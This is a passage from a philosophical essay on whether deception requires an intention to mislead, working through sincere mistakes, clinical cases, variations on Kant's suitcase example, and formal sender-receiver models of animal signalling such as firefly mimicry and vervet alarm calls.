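Krstić describes the idea that mistakes and accidents can't be deception as "one of our most fundamental pre-theoretical intuitions". That is a claim about how people think before they study the subject, so evidence about ordinary speakers would bear on it. In that passage, he supports the claim by citing other theorists who agree and by the argument about success.

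Research on how people use such words has often focused on "lie". Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published one of the best-known studies in 1981, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows some of its examples. In one, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. According to the encyclopedia, Mary isn't lying, even if she is attempting to deceive John. Her case is nearly the reverse of Mele's, since he said something false and meant to inform. Neither lied on the traditional definition, but we can't infer from this whether Mele deceived anyone.

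Later experiments have asked whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. PhilArchive's *Results for 'intention to deceive'*, a list of papers with abstracts, includes several:

- Ronja Rutschmann and Alex Wiegmann (2017) ran two experiments to test the claim that people can lie without intending to deceive. They used five scenarios and three kinds of lie.
- Angelo Turri and John Turri (2016) ran four experiments, in which participants read short scenarios and judged them, to test the view that a lie is a dishonest assertion made in order to deceive.
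- Grzegorz Gaszczyk and Aleksandra Krogulska (2024) ran three studies on false explanations. They compared explanations that the speaker knows to be false with others that differ only in having a deceptive intention behind them. They report that the results put some pressure on the view that lies are simply insincere assertions.

These experiments concern speakers who don't believe what they say, or the definition of lying more generally, whereas Mele believed what he told his son. Even if everyone agreed that lying requires an intention to deceive, it would not follow that deceiving requires one. The phrase "intention to deceive" is not much evidence that people can deceive without intending to. It may suggest this because we rarely speak of an intention to swindle unless the swindle hasn't happened yet, but we can also speak of an intention to deceive when the deception has only been attempted.

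In another paper on the PhilArchive list, I. J. Handley-Miner and colleagues (2023) showed participants claims of fact along with the truth about them, and asked them to classify the claims. Their two studies involved 1,181 people and 16,248 observations. According to the paper's title, the intentions of a source can affect what people think qualifies as true. If a speaker's purpose can influence even the use of "true", it might well influence the use of "deceive". That would fit Krstić's claim, but the experiment wasn't about deceiving, and even if purpose influences how people use "deceive", deceiving may not require it.

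A more direct test would be to give people the story about the keys and ask whether Mele deceived his son. Researchers should also offer "misled" as an answer, since people might otherwise choose "deceived" just to record that the son ended up with a false belief. They could also vary how carefully Mele had checked the desk. If people called him a deceiver only when he had been careless, the results would support the proposal about fault and count against both Mele and Krstić.

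Asking people to judge the story would be better than asking them for a definition. In discussing self-deception, Mele says he takes common-sense judgments about cases seriously, but common-sense theories of what happens in them much less so. Krstić's claim about intuition is most plausible as a report about cases, but Mele and the philosophers who hold that one can deceive by mistake judge cases differently.

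### Unintended deception in the clinic

Whether sincere speakers can deceive has some practical importance in medicine, where patients rely on what they are told and usually can't check it. Clinicians commonly accept that they should not deceive patients, but Hardman began his exchange with Colgrove by pointing out, in *Pretending to care*, that deception sometimes seems to be in a patient's best interest. He thought the conflict came partly from focusing too narrowly on what patients believe. He doubted that it was always deceptive for a doctor to encourage hope, or to act as if a treatment were more straightforwardly effective than the evidence suggests.

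Hardman defined deception in medicine as introducing or sustaining a patient's false belief about their condition or treatment. In one of his examples, an acupuncturist tells a patient that his back pain comes from a disruption of his "vital energy". She sincerely believes this, based on research that is not credible by the standards of modern medicine. Hardman suggested that one could say she was unintentionally attempting to deceive her patient.

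Colgrove (2022), in *Deception, intention and clinical practice*, replies that counting unintentional acts as deception has absurd consequences. He imagines a patient with type 2 diabetes who thinks that his doctor telling him to monitor his blood sugar would prove that all doctors are pawns of the drug industry. The doctor gives him this correct advice, which strengthens his false belief. On Hardman's definition, Colgrove says, the doctor has deceived him. Doctors could then deceive patients even while speaking truthfully and plainly, on the best available evidence. Colgrove concludes that deception requires an intention to introduce or sustain the false belief. In a footnote, he wonders whether "unintentionally attempting" is a contradiction.

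Strictly, the example falls outside the definition, because the patient's belief is about doctors in general and Hardman mentioned only beliefs about the patient's own condition or treatment. But the example is easy to fix. Suppose the patient thinks that doctors talk about blood sugar only to hide that someone has cancer. The same correct advice then gives him a false belief about his condition.

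Hardman calls Colgrove's case somewhat unusual, but he doesn't defend his definition against it. Instead of intention, Hardman would add responsibility.

The blood sugar case gives no reason to prefer intention to responsibility as the condition for deceiving. The doctor didn't intend the patient to believe anything false, and she isn't responsible for his strange inference, since she had no reason to expect it. Under either condition, she didn't deceive him. To choose between the conditions, we need a case in which someone is responsible for a false belief she didn't mean to cause.

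The acupuncturist may be such a person. She offers a professional opinion to someone who depends on it, and perhaps she could have found out that the research was poor. If so, a definition based on responsibility would probably count her as a deceiver, while Colgrove's would not. Under the responsibility-based definition, whether Mele deceived anyone would depend on details that his story omits. He would hardly be at fault if he had seen the keys on the desk a minute earlier and somebody had since moved them, but he might be if he had not looked at the desk for a week and spoke with complete confidence.

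Mele also says, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people are often responsible for deceiving unintentionally, for instance if they were careless in checking the facts or in stating them. But he treats responsibility as a further question about someone who has already deceived, while for Hardman it helps to determine whether the person has deceived anyone at all.

Colgrove can answer that we can criticise careless clinicians without calling them deceivers. He discusses a doctor who prescribes antibiotics just to save time and doesn't care what the patient believes about them. If the doctor doesn't intend to cause a false belief, Colgrove says, he is not deceiving the patient, but he may well be bullshitting, which means speaking or acting without concern for the truth. That can be a serious fault in a doctor. The acupuncturist has a different fault. She does care about the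 truth but has relied on poor evidence, so "careless" or "incompetent" would describe her more precisely than "deceptive".

Colgrove also insists that whether a doctor deceives is a separate question from whether she acts appropriately, and Hardman agrees. This is slightly at odds with Hardman's own proposal, because to decide whether the acupuncturist is responsible for her patient's false belief, we have to ask how much research a practitioner ought to check, which is partly a question about good practice. The two questions are still distinct, though, because a doctor can be responsible for deceiving a patient and still have been right to do it.

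A greater difficulty is that some people mislead on purpose without being responsible in the sense that matters for blame. Suppose robbers force a bank clerk at gunpoint to tell customers that the branch has closed because of a gas leak. He means them to believe it, and they do. Few people would blame him, but he has surely deceived them. Hardman could reply that the clerk is responsible in the weaker sense that something he did caused the false belief. But in that sense, Mele is responsible for what his son believed no matter how carefully he checked the desk, and the doctor is arguably responsible for what her patient concluded about blood sugar. A definition that used this weaker sense would be nearly as broad as the one Hardman gave up.

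Hardman could instead allow that either an intention to mislead or culpable carelessness is enough for deception. The clerk would then be a deceiver because of his intention, and the acupuncturist because of her carelessness, if she was careless. This gives plausible results, but Colgrove could fairly ask why both should be called deceivers when "negligent" already describes one of them.

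## The packed suitcase: ambiguous words and conduct

Mele and the acupuncturist each told someone a falsehood. People also mislead others without saying anything false, when someone misunderstands their words or draws the wrong conclusion from their actions. Kant's man who packs a bag to catch a thief misleads in this way on purpose, but he could have packed the same bag without meaning to mislead anyone.

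The example comes from Kant's lectures on ethics. Mahon (2003), in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*, warns that Kant based these lectures on textbooks by Alexander Baumgarten and was not necessarily giving his own views. Kant also defined lying in his published works. According to Bacin (2022), in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty*, one work defines a lie as an intentional untruth in the expression of one's thoughts, and another as an intentionally untrue declaration to someone else. The packer does not lie under these definitions because he declares nothing, but they leave open whether he deceives.

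Suppose Ruth's neighbour Martin packs a suitcase in front of his bedroom window one Friday evening. Ruth watches from across the street and concludes that he is going away for the weekend, but he is staying at home. We can tell several versions of this story that differ only in what Martin has in mind.

### Three definitions

Under Carson's definition, one person deceives another if and only if he intentionally causes her to believe something that is false and that he doesn't believe to be true. This definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, differs from the traditional one only in its clause about what the deceiver believes.

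Chisholm and Feehan's definition is much broader. The victim can acquire a false belief, keep one, lose a true belief, or fail to acquire a true one. The deceiver can cause any of these results (deception "by commission") or allow it (deception "by omission"), which makes eight ways of deceiving. He needn't do either intentionally.

The encyclopedia objects to the half of this list that concerns true beliefs. Someone who hides part of the newspaper so that another person won't learn of a distant earthquake keeps her ignorant but doesn't give her a false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is likewise different from thinking that it is Riga. If deception also required no intention, a tall man who stands in front of a child at a parade would be deceiving her, because he prevents her from acquiring true beliefs about the band. The suitcase avoids this problem, since Ruth always ends up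 with a false belief.

| What Martin has in mind | Traditional definition | Carson | Chisholm and Feehan |
|---|---|---|---|
| He packs for another reason and never thinks of Ruth | No | No | Yes |
| He later learns of her mistake and says nothing | No | No | Yes |
| He foresees her mistake and packs anyway, for his own reason | Only if foreseeing is intending | Only if foreseeing is intending | Yes |
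| He gives no thought to what she will conclude and wouldn't care | No | No | Yes |
| He wants her to think he is leaving, but doesn't know whether he is | No | Yes | Yes |
| He packs so that she will wrongly think he is leaving | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Misleading without noticing

In the first version, a decorator is coming in the morning and Martin has to empty his wardrobe. It doesn't occur to him that anyone might be watching. He causes Ruth's false belief, but he neither wants nor expects it.

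Steffi did something similar with words when she told Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians." Paul naturally thought of C. S. Lewis, though she meant David Lewis. What she meant was true, but she was speaking to Paul and wanted him to form a belief about the talk, so she had some reason to consider how he would take the name. Martin wasn't telling anybody anything. Someone who thinks deceiving depends on fault might therefore treat the two cases differently. Perhaps Steffi should have said which Lewis she meant, especially if she knew that Paul collected the Narnia books, whereas Martin doesn't owe passersby an explanation of his luggage.

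Under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, both of them are deceivers, and so is a woman who carries an umbrella to lean on, if a passer-by takes it as a sign of rain. People would deceive strangers every day without finding out. A defender of the definition can accept this, since he may think most deceiving is harmless and nobody's fault. But if Ruth told Martin about her mistake, it would be strange for him to reply, "I'm afraid I deceived you without meaning to." The same words would sound rather better from Steffi, perhaps because she was at least trying to tell Paul something.

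### Saying nothing

Suppose Martin closes the suitcase and goes down to the garden, where he overhears Ruth telling the postman that Martin is going away for the weekend. He doesn't correct her. His packing was still innocent, so if he deceives her, he does it by keeping silent.

For Chisholm and Feehan this is deception by omission, since Martin allows Ruth to continue in a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an adult who doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. The other two definitions require the deceiver to cause something. Carson allows for causing someone to persist in a false belief, but that normally means the person would have given it up if the deceiver hadn't acted. Ruth would have gone on believing that Martin was leaving even if he had been out of earshot.

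If he instead asked the decorator to park round the corner so that Ruth wouldn't see the van, he would be a cause of her staying mistaken. Silence can even amount to a statement. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a Californian perjury case that the encyclopedia discusses, a prospective juror kept silent and didn't raise his hand in response to questions, and the court treated this as a negative answer.

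Silence after a question can also mislead without being a statement. Bacin quotes a case from Kant's lectures in which a thief who knows that I have money asks whether I have it on me. If I keep silent, he concludes that I do. He may be right, but if I had left the money at home, the same silence would mislead him. He treats my silence as evidence because he expected an answer. Ruth hasn't asked Martin anything, so she can't infer anything from his silence.

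*Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006), which draws on their correspondence, argues that allowing someone to remain ignorant of something is a form of reticence that isn't deceptive. One can accept this and still think that Martin deceives Ruth, because she isn't merely ignorant of his plans. She has a false belief about them, and he leaves it uncorrected by staying silent.

The better reason for saying that Martin doesn't deceive Ruth is that he does nothing to keep her in her mistake. But this reason may not cover every omission. Suppose a surgeon overhears a patient telling his wife that his tumour is benign. The surgeon knows that it is malignant but walks on without correcting him. Many people would say that she deceived him, though she did no more to keep him in error than Martin did with Ruth. The obvious difference is that she owes her patient the truth, whereas Martin doesn't owe Ruth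 the truth about his weekend. If that is why the surgeon counts as a deceiver, then fault matters to deception by omission. A defender of the traditional definition would answer that the surgeon wrongs her patient by withholding the truth, and that we can condemn this without calling it deception.

Intention can also matter when someone stays silent. Martin might say nothing because crossing the road is too much trouble, or because he wants Ruth to think he has somewhere to go. The encyclopedia sets out a definition, between Carson's and Chisholm and Feehan's, that counts omissions as deception only if they are intentional. On that definition, Martin deceives Ruth if he stays silent to seem sociable, but it is less clear that he does if he is just lazy.

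### Is a foreseen false belief an intended one?

This time Martin notices Ruth at her window before he starts packing. He realises what she will think, but the decorator is coming at eight and the wardrobe has to be empty, so he packs.

In the film *Yes Man* (2008), Carl has to say "yes" to everything as part of a game. Alison, who doesn't know about the game, asks him to move in with her. He doesn't really want to, but he says yes because the rules require it, knowing she will think he wants to. Like Martin, Carl acts for a reason of his own and foresees that someone else will form a false belief.

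Jeremy Bentham called such results "obliquely" intentional, meaning that the person foresees them as likely consequences of what he does but doesn't aim at them. Lawyers often illustrate the idea with a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on his own luggage. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but he knows they will die, and hardly anyone would acquit him of murder just because he didn't want them dead. On this doctrine, a person intends the foreseen results he accepts as well as those he wants. Martin and Carl would then have intentionally caused beliefs they knew to be false, so they would be deceivers even on the traditional definition.

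The opposing view is familiar from the principle of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. He held that someone who kills an attacker in self-defence may intend only to save his own life. Like Mele's account of the punch that ruptured capillaries, the principle distinguishes what someone aims at from what he merely expects to happen. A person still needs a good enough reason to cause a harm he foresees.

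One way to tell whether someone intends a result is to ask what he would have done if it had not happened. If the phone had rung and Ruth had left her window, Martin would have gone on packing, whereas a man packing to mislead her would have waited for her to come back. If Alison had laughed and refused to believe Carl, he would still have kept to the rules of his game. By this test, neither Martin nor Carl intended the false belief.

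Supporters of oblique intention can point out that the traditional definition already requires a deceiver only to know that the belief is false, not to intend it to be false. A dishonest dealer who tells a customer that a car's brakes are sound intends her to believe it and knows it is false, but he would prefer it to be true, since she would then be less likely to come back and complain. If knowledge is enough for the falsity, they can argue, it should also be enough for a deceiver to know that the other person will form the belief. But the dealer needs the customer to hold the belief in order to sell the car, whereas Martin does not use Ruth's belief for anything.

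The aircraft example also doesn't establish that the bomber intends the deaths. The bomber must answer for them, but people can be answerable for results they didn't intend. And the doctrine gives an odd result when applied to ordinary speech. Suppose a doctor correctly tells a radio audience that a drug halves the risk of a rare disease, and explains this as clearly as she can in the time she has. She knows that some of her million listeners will wrongly conclude that half of all people who don't take the drug will get the disease, and she accepts this in order to inform the rest. If foreseen beliefs are intended, she intentionally deceives those listeners, and hardly anybody could speak to a large audience without deceiving some of it.

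A supporter could say that people intend a foreseen result only if they accept it without a good reason. That would clear the doctor, but it would make her intentions depend on whether she is at fault, which seems a separate question from what she was trying to do. In an experiment Joshua Knobe published in 2003, participants read about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing how it will affect the environment and not caring. Most said that he harmed the environment intentionally if the effect was bad, but few said that he helped it intentionally if the effect was good. People's use of "intentionally" may already include some blame, so their verdicts on Carl wouldn't show whether he was trying to influence what Alison believed.

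Carl does seem more of a deceiver than Martin. Both foresaw a false belief and accepted it, so foresight can't explain the difference, but it matters that Carl was answering a question. He told Alison something he didn't mean, which is roughly what Kant's published definition of a lie describes. Bacin argues that on Kant's account a lie need not involve any intention to deceive, so Carl could be a liar in Kant's sense even if he didn't care what Alison believed. Anyone who answers "yes" also normally wants the other person to take it as an answer. So Carl did intend Alison to think that he was accepting, and she could easily infer from this that he wanted to live with her. Martin wasn't answering anyone, so his case is a better test of whether foresight is enough for deception, and it seems more natural to say that he let Ruth misread him than that he deceived her.

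### Not caring and not knowing

Martin might be indifferent to what Ruth thinks in either of two ways. He might give no thought to how the packing will look, and change nothing even if he did. On the traditional definition and on Carson's, he then doesn't deceive her, because he doesn't intend her to believe anything. Or he might realise that she will misread him and not mind. That is the same as the case where he foresees her mistake, except that he has less sympathy for her.

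Someone can also be indifferent to whether a claim is true but care very much whether others believe it. Bas van Fraassen's example of the untested bridge, which prompted the change in Carson's definition, can be a case of this. Michael has no idea whether the bridge is safe, but he cares what Gertrude thinks, since he sets out to persuade her that it is.

Suppose Martin is in the same state of mind because his firm may send him to Leeds for the weekend and he has no idea whether it will. He packs at the window so that Ruth will think he is leaving and won't ask him to look after her dog. The firm never rings, and he stays at home. According to Carson's definition he has deceived her, because he intentionally caused a false belief that he didn't hold himself. He hasn't deceived her under the traditional definition, because he didn't believe that she was wrong.

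Carson's verdict seems better, but a defender of the traditional definition can reply with Bacin's distinction between deceiving people about a state of affairs and deceiving them about one's own thoughts. Michael may have led Gertrude to think he knew about the bridge, and Martin led Ruth to think he had decided to go. Both men knew these beliefs were false, so on the traditional definition they did deceive, though about their own thoughts.

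This reply has the advantage of making deceiving depend less on luck. If the bridge had been safe, Michael would have done the same thing, but Carson's definition wouldn't count him as having deceived Gertrude about it. He would still have deceived her about what he knew. But the reply doesn't work in every case. Suppose Michael hands Gertrude an engineer's report he found in a drawer and hasn't read, and tells her to judge for herself. The report is wrong, and she relies on it. She may form no belief about what Michael knows, but he has persuaded her, on purpose, of something he had no reason to think true. If that is deceiving, the traditional definition is too narrow.

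### Packing to mislead

Finally, suppose Martin packs because he wants Ruth to think, wrongly, that he is going away. Under all three definitions, he is a deceiver, and so is Kant's packer once the thief believes the packer is leaving.

The good purpose of catching a thief doesn't change this. Mahon quotes John Stuart Mill's distinction between an intention, which is what a person wills to do, and a motive, which is the feeling that makes him will it. Kant's packer may have a respectable motive, but he still intends the thief to be mistaken. *Lying, Deception and Kant* mentions an innocent woman who hangs her hat some distance from herself to draw an enemy's fire. She deceives the enemy, but the paper suggests that even people who think lying is always wrong would allow her to do this.

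People can also choose words because they expect others to misread them. When Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", he used the present tense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the remark as an attempt to make people believe that there had never been one. In another of its examples, an academic books a hotel room as "Dr." in the hope that the staff will take him for a physician, who would typically be richer. If Steffi had wanted a bigger audience and known that Paul loved Narnia, she could likewise have told him about "Lewis and the Christians" in the same words, and he would have had no way to tell that she meant to mislead him.

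### What differs when the evidence doesn't

In every version, Ruth sees the same scene from her window, reasons equally well and makes the same mistake. So if Martin deceives her in only some versions, the explanation must have to do with him, rather than with how gullible she was or how misleading the suitcase was. Chisholm and Feehan can avoid this conclusion by saying that he deceives her in every version but is more to blame in some than in others.

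Martin's intention can affect what he does as well as what he thinks. If he is packing to mislead Ruth and she doesn't look up, he can turn on a brighter lamp or carry the suitcase past her gate. He won't do either if he is packing for the decorator. Ruth's mistake is therefore less of a coincidence when he wants her to make it, even if his first attempt works.

Martin's story can be changed to separate the intention to mislead from fault. Suppose Ruth relies on him to let her nurse in at weekends, and he has promised to warn her whenever he goes away. He packs for the decorator without thinking of this, and she spends a worried evening looking for someone else. He is at fault, because he should have realised how the suitcase would look to her. Yet "misled" seems a better word than "deceived" for what he did. The woman with the hat, by contrast, deceived the gunman and did nothing wrong.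 If both verdicts are right, being at fault for misleading someone is neither necessary nor sufficient for deceiving them.

Benefit is harder to assess from a single case. The Martin who packs for the decorator might gain from being misread, for instance by collecting a reward if a wanted burglar also thinks the house is empty and breaks in. That gain wouldn't make him a deceiver, and Kant's packer would still be one if the thief knocked him down and escaped with the silver. But theories of deception based on benefit usually concern signals that benefit their senders systematically, so a single outcome doesn't refute them.

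Function is even harder to separate from intention in this story. The packing's function is to mislead Ruth if Martin packs for that purpose, and to empty the wardrobe if he packs for the decorator. As long as he knows his own plans, he counts as deceiving her under both proposals or under neither.

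## Fireflies and false alarms: signals sent without intentions

Martin could pack a suitcase to mislead Ruth because he could think about what she would believe. Some fireflies regularly mislead other fireflies and eat them, though they almost certainly can't think about what other fireflies believe.

On summer nights, male fireflies of the genus Photinus flash as they fly over meadows. If a Photinus female on the ground answers with the right flash, the male comes down and mates with her. A female of another genus, Photuris, may also answer him as a Photinus female would, and she eats him when he comes down.

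The male errs much as a driver does when he takes a mirage for water, since both respond sensibly to a sign that is usually reliable. But a mirage would form even if it never misled anyone, whereas Photuris females presumably keep answering Photinus males because some of the males fly down to them. Biologists who call the females' signals deceptive need something other than intention to distinguish deception from error.

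### True, false and mistaken alarms

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When researchers played recordings of the leopard call to wild vervets, those on the ground often ran for the trees. The call also affects leopards, which hunt by ambush and gain little by staying once their prey has seen them. In *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) alarm calls to leopards (Panthera pardus) function as a predator deterrent*, Isbell and Bidner (2016) fitted GPS collars to vervets and leopards in Kenya and recorded the calls at the vervets' sleeping site. On three nights, a collared leopard was within 200 metres when the calls began. Each time, it changed direction and was at least 200 metres away within half an hour. On four nights when the vervets didn't call, the leopards kept moving forward along the river. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a true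 alarm can benefit the caller too, so benefit alone can't be what makes an alarm deceptive.

Kitui, a low-ranking male vervet, gave the leopard alarm when a strange male tried to join his group. There was no leopard, but the call sent the other monkeys up the trees and temporarily kept the newcomer out. Once, Kitui climbed down and crossed open ground towards the newcomer's tree while still giving the alarm, which he would hardly have done if he had been thinking about what his rival believed.

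Kitui's story comes from fieldwork by Cheney and Seyfarth. In *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (1996), they argue that monkeys don't seem to credit others with mental states different from their own. If so, monkeys don't call in order to change what others believe. Listeners learn what tends to go with each call and respond accordingly. Kitui may have wanted his rival to go away without having any idea that a false belief would make him leave, or the newcomer may have alarmed him.

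Suppose another vervet mistakes a bush for a leopard in poor light and gives the same call. The others run for the trees again. They can't tell this alarm from Kitui's, and it leaves them just as wrong. But the caller has made the same sort of mistake Mele made about his son's keys, and a theory that satisfies the stronger form of the Error Condition has to exclude this case.

Vervets rarely do what Kitui did. According to Isbell and Bidner, males seldom give the leopard alarm to strange males and other groups, so it remains a reliable sign of a leopard. If a male did it often, other vervets would probably stop responding to him. When Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one individual's leopard alarm to a vervet with no leopard nearby, she soon stopped responding to it, but still responded strongly to the same individual's eagle alarm.

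The evidence of regular false alarms is better in other species. *Can monkeys mislead* (Akst, 2009) reports an experiment in which low-ranking capuchin monkeys gave predator calls that drove higher-ranking ones away from food. The trick has limited success because other capuchins often ignore alarms given in these situations. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch, 2019) describes the fork-tailed drongo, a bird that steals prey from meerkats by scaring them away with false alarms.

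### Senders and receivers

To compare such cases without guessing what animals think, biologists and philosophers use the sender-receiver game, a model devised by the philosopher David Lewis. In the game, the world is in one of several states, such as "leopard" or "no leopard". The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Each then gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act.

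The sender's strategy is a rule for which signal to send in each state, and the receiver's strategy is a rule for how to act on each signal. Neither player needs a mind, because natural selection can spread a rule if animals that follow it leave more offspring than animals that follow another. Lewis studied games in which the players' interests coincide. Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), also considered games in which their interests conflict, and applied the model to creatures as simple as bacteria.

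A signal has no meaning in this model apart from the way senders use it. If vervets gave the leopard alarm equally often whether or not there was a leopard, hearing it would make a leopard no more likely. Skyrms therefore measures the information in a signal by how far it changes the probability of each state:

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q|m) / P(q))

Here P(q) is the probability of state q before the signal, and P(q|m) is its probability given signal m. The logarithm counts doublings. A signal that doubles a state's probability carries one bit of information about it, one that quadruples it carries two bits, and one that leaves it unchanged carries none. If the signal makes the state less likely, the figure is negative. These probabilities depend on how often each state occurs with the signal, and they needn't be anyone's degrees of belief.

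Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a given spot in the meadow has a Photinus female with probability 0.2, a Photuris female with probability 0.05, and neither with probability 0.75. Both kinds of female always answer a male's flash, and nothing else does. He therefore gets an answer with probability 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Given an answer, the probability of a mate is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, and the probability of a predator is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

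| What is there | Before the answering flash | After it | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Predator | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 | Minus infinity |

A Photuris female's flash is misinformation because it raises the probability of a mate when there isn't one. But a Photinus female's honest flash is misinformation too, because it raises the probability of a predator when there isn't one. The amounts don't distinguish the two flashes either, since each raises the probability of whichever is absent, mate or predator, by two bits.

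Skyrms adds two further conditions, so he doesn't conclude that the honest female is deceiving. As Artiga and Paternotte set out his view, a signal is deceptive only if it carries misinformation and signals of its type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. Skyrms determines whether a player gains or loses by comparing its payoff with what it would have got if the receiver had known the true state.

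Suppose that mating is worth 10 to the male, dying is worth −30, and staying in the air is worth 0. Coming down to a flash is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so males who come down do better than males who never do, even though one flash in five is a predator's lure. If a male had known that a particular flash came from a predator, he would have stayed in the air and she would have gone hungry, so her flash benefits her and harms him. If he had known that it came from a mate, he would have come down anyway. By Skyrms's comparison, the mate's flash gains her nothing extra and does him no harm, so it isn't deceptive.

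In this example, the lure differs from the honest flash only in who benefits and who is harmed. The same test excludes the vervet who mistook a bush for a leopard. His call was misinformation, but he ran for the trees with the others and lost feeding time, and callers don't systematically gain from such errors.

The lure also works only while predators are fairly scarce. If Photuris females were twice as common, one flash in three would come from a predator, and a male that came down would lose about 3.3 on average. Selection would then favour males that ignored the flash. Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed defining deceptive uses of a signal as those that would undermine the receiver's response if they became more common. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that some misleading signals can benefit their senders without giving receivers any reason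 to respond differently, however common they become.

### Misusing a signal

If even an honest flash is misinformation, the first condition may be wrong. McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) replaces it with a condition about the whole population of senders. Receivers learn how senders use a signal on average and respond to that. A sender misuses the signal if she uses it differently from the average and, as a result, receivers underestimate the probability of the true state and overestimate that of some false state. If most people who say "I love you" mean it, a seducer who doesn't mean it benefits from their honesty. McWhirter keeps Skyrms's other conditions, that the sender benefits and the receiver is made worse off.

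The Photuris female misuses the flash if we count both kinds of female as one population of senders. The male assigns a probability of 0.8 to finding a mate, which is right for flashes in general, but the correct figure for her flashes is zero. But by McWhirter's test the Photinus female also misuses the signal, because the correct figure for her flashes is 1 and the male underestimates it. Birch makes the general point that a sender can depart from average use by conveying more information than others do. We therefore again have to use benefit and harm to distinguish the honest flash from the lure.

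McWhirter's approach handles ordinary mistakes well. All vervets sometimes mistake a bush for a leopard, and receivers' responses already allow for that, so a vervet who errs as often as the others doesn't misuse the call. An unusually short-sighted vervet does misuse it, because a leopard is less likely when he calls than when an average vervet calls, and the others, who don't know this, overestimate the danger. Although he is doing his best, he would count as a deceiver if he gained from his errors.

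Artiga and Paternotte raise a similar objection. They imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population start misusing a call. On McWhirter's definition, the mutants deceive the others at once, as long as the mutants benefit and the others are harmed. Artiga and Paternotte think this is more like a collective error, because the mutation did not spread as a result of its effect on receivers.

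Fallis and Lewis argue that deception doesn't require misuse. They imagine a species with three equally common kinds of female. The first can mate on land or on the beach, the second, which is amphibious, in water or on the beach, and the third only in water. The first two kinds do best on the beach, but males would rather meet the first on land and the second in the water. Every female follows the same rule, under which the first kind sends the "land" signal seven times in nine and the "amphibious" signal twice in nine, and the second kind does the reverse. When an amphibious female sends the "land" signal, the probability that she is amphibious falls from a third to two ninths, and the male takes her to the beach, as suits her. She has misled him to her advantage while following the common practice.

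The males may still be fooled even if they have learned how reliable this signal is, though McWhirter could argue that this knowledge means nobody fools them. A poker player can know that his opponent sometimes bluffs, and even how often, and still fall for her bluffs.

### Making the receiver less accurate

Fallis and Lewis accept Skyrms's idea that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that the sender benefits from sending, but they think he gets the details wrong, starting with his definition of "misleading". A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from a third to a half. One of those two is empty, so the probability of something false has gone up, which Skyrms's test counts as misinformation. Yet you have only learned that the ball isn't under the third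 cup, which is true and useful.

Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. By this measure, the honest flash doesn't mislead, since it raises the probability of a mate from 0.2 to 0.8 when there is one. Awkwardly, the Photuris female's lure doesn't mislead either. Her flash raises the probability of a predator from 0.05 to 0.2 when there is one, and it rules out the false possibility that neither a mate nor a predator is there. Mates remain four times as likely as predators, so the male can learn from the flash that a female of some kind is there, but nothing about which kind. Fallis and Lewis conclude that once such mimicry has become stable, a Photuris female is sneaky but doesn't deceive the male.

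They add that the flash did mislead males when the mimicry began. If only one Photuris female in a hundred answers Photinus males, the probability of a predator given a flash is about 0.0025, far below the original 0.05. Her flash therefore makes the male's probabilities less accurate, as one would expect of a deceiver.

So whether a particular Photuris female deceives a particular male depends on how many others do the same. That seems odd, because her flash, his response and her meal don't change. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether we should stop calling the flash deceptive once the prey have "priced in" the predators. It compares this with an executive's question: "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" One reason to think the flash can still be deceptive is that the male can't avoid the predators and still find mates, so he has to take the risk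 or give up mating.

It is also hard to say exactly when the deception would end, because philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy. On the logarithmic rule, only the probability of the true state matters. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all the states, so a lower score is better. Suppose that a quarter of the Photuris females answer. When one of them does, the probability of a predator rises from 0.05 to about 0.059, so the male becomes more accurate on the logarithmic rule. But the flash also raises the probability of a mate to about 0.94, and his Brier score rises from about 1.5 to about 1.8, so he becomes less accurate on that measure. If all the predators answer, his Brier score falls to about 1.3, and the flash makes him more accurate on both rules. Birch objects that it is unclear what the theory implies when the rules conflict, and that a biologist in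 the field could hardly apply it.

In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis changed their account of a signal's content so that mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. They accept that the receiver of a mimic's signal learns something true: he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But if the content of the flash is simply that a mate is present, a predator's flash can be false even though the male's probabilities have improved.

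### Benefit that explains the signal

Fallis and Lewis's other correction concerns the sender's benefit, which they think matters because it shows the misleading was no accident. Suppose a vervet mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the alarm just as a rival happens to be approaching. The rival flees and the caller gains. Skyrms would exclude this case because the benefit isn't systematic, but whether it is systematic depends on how we group the calls. Leopard alarms given at bushes don't generally benefit the caller, but those given while a rival is approaching may benefit him every time, even if the rival has nothing to do with why he calls.

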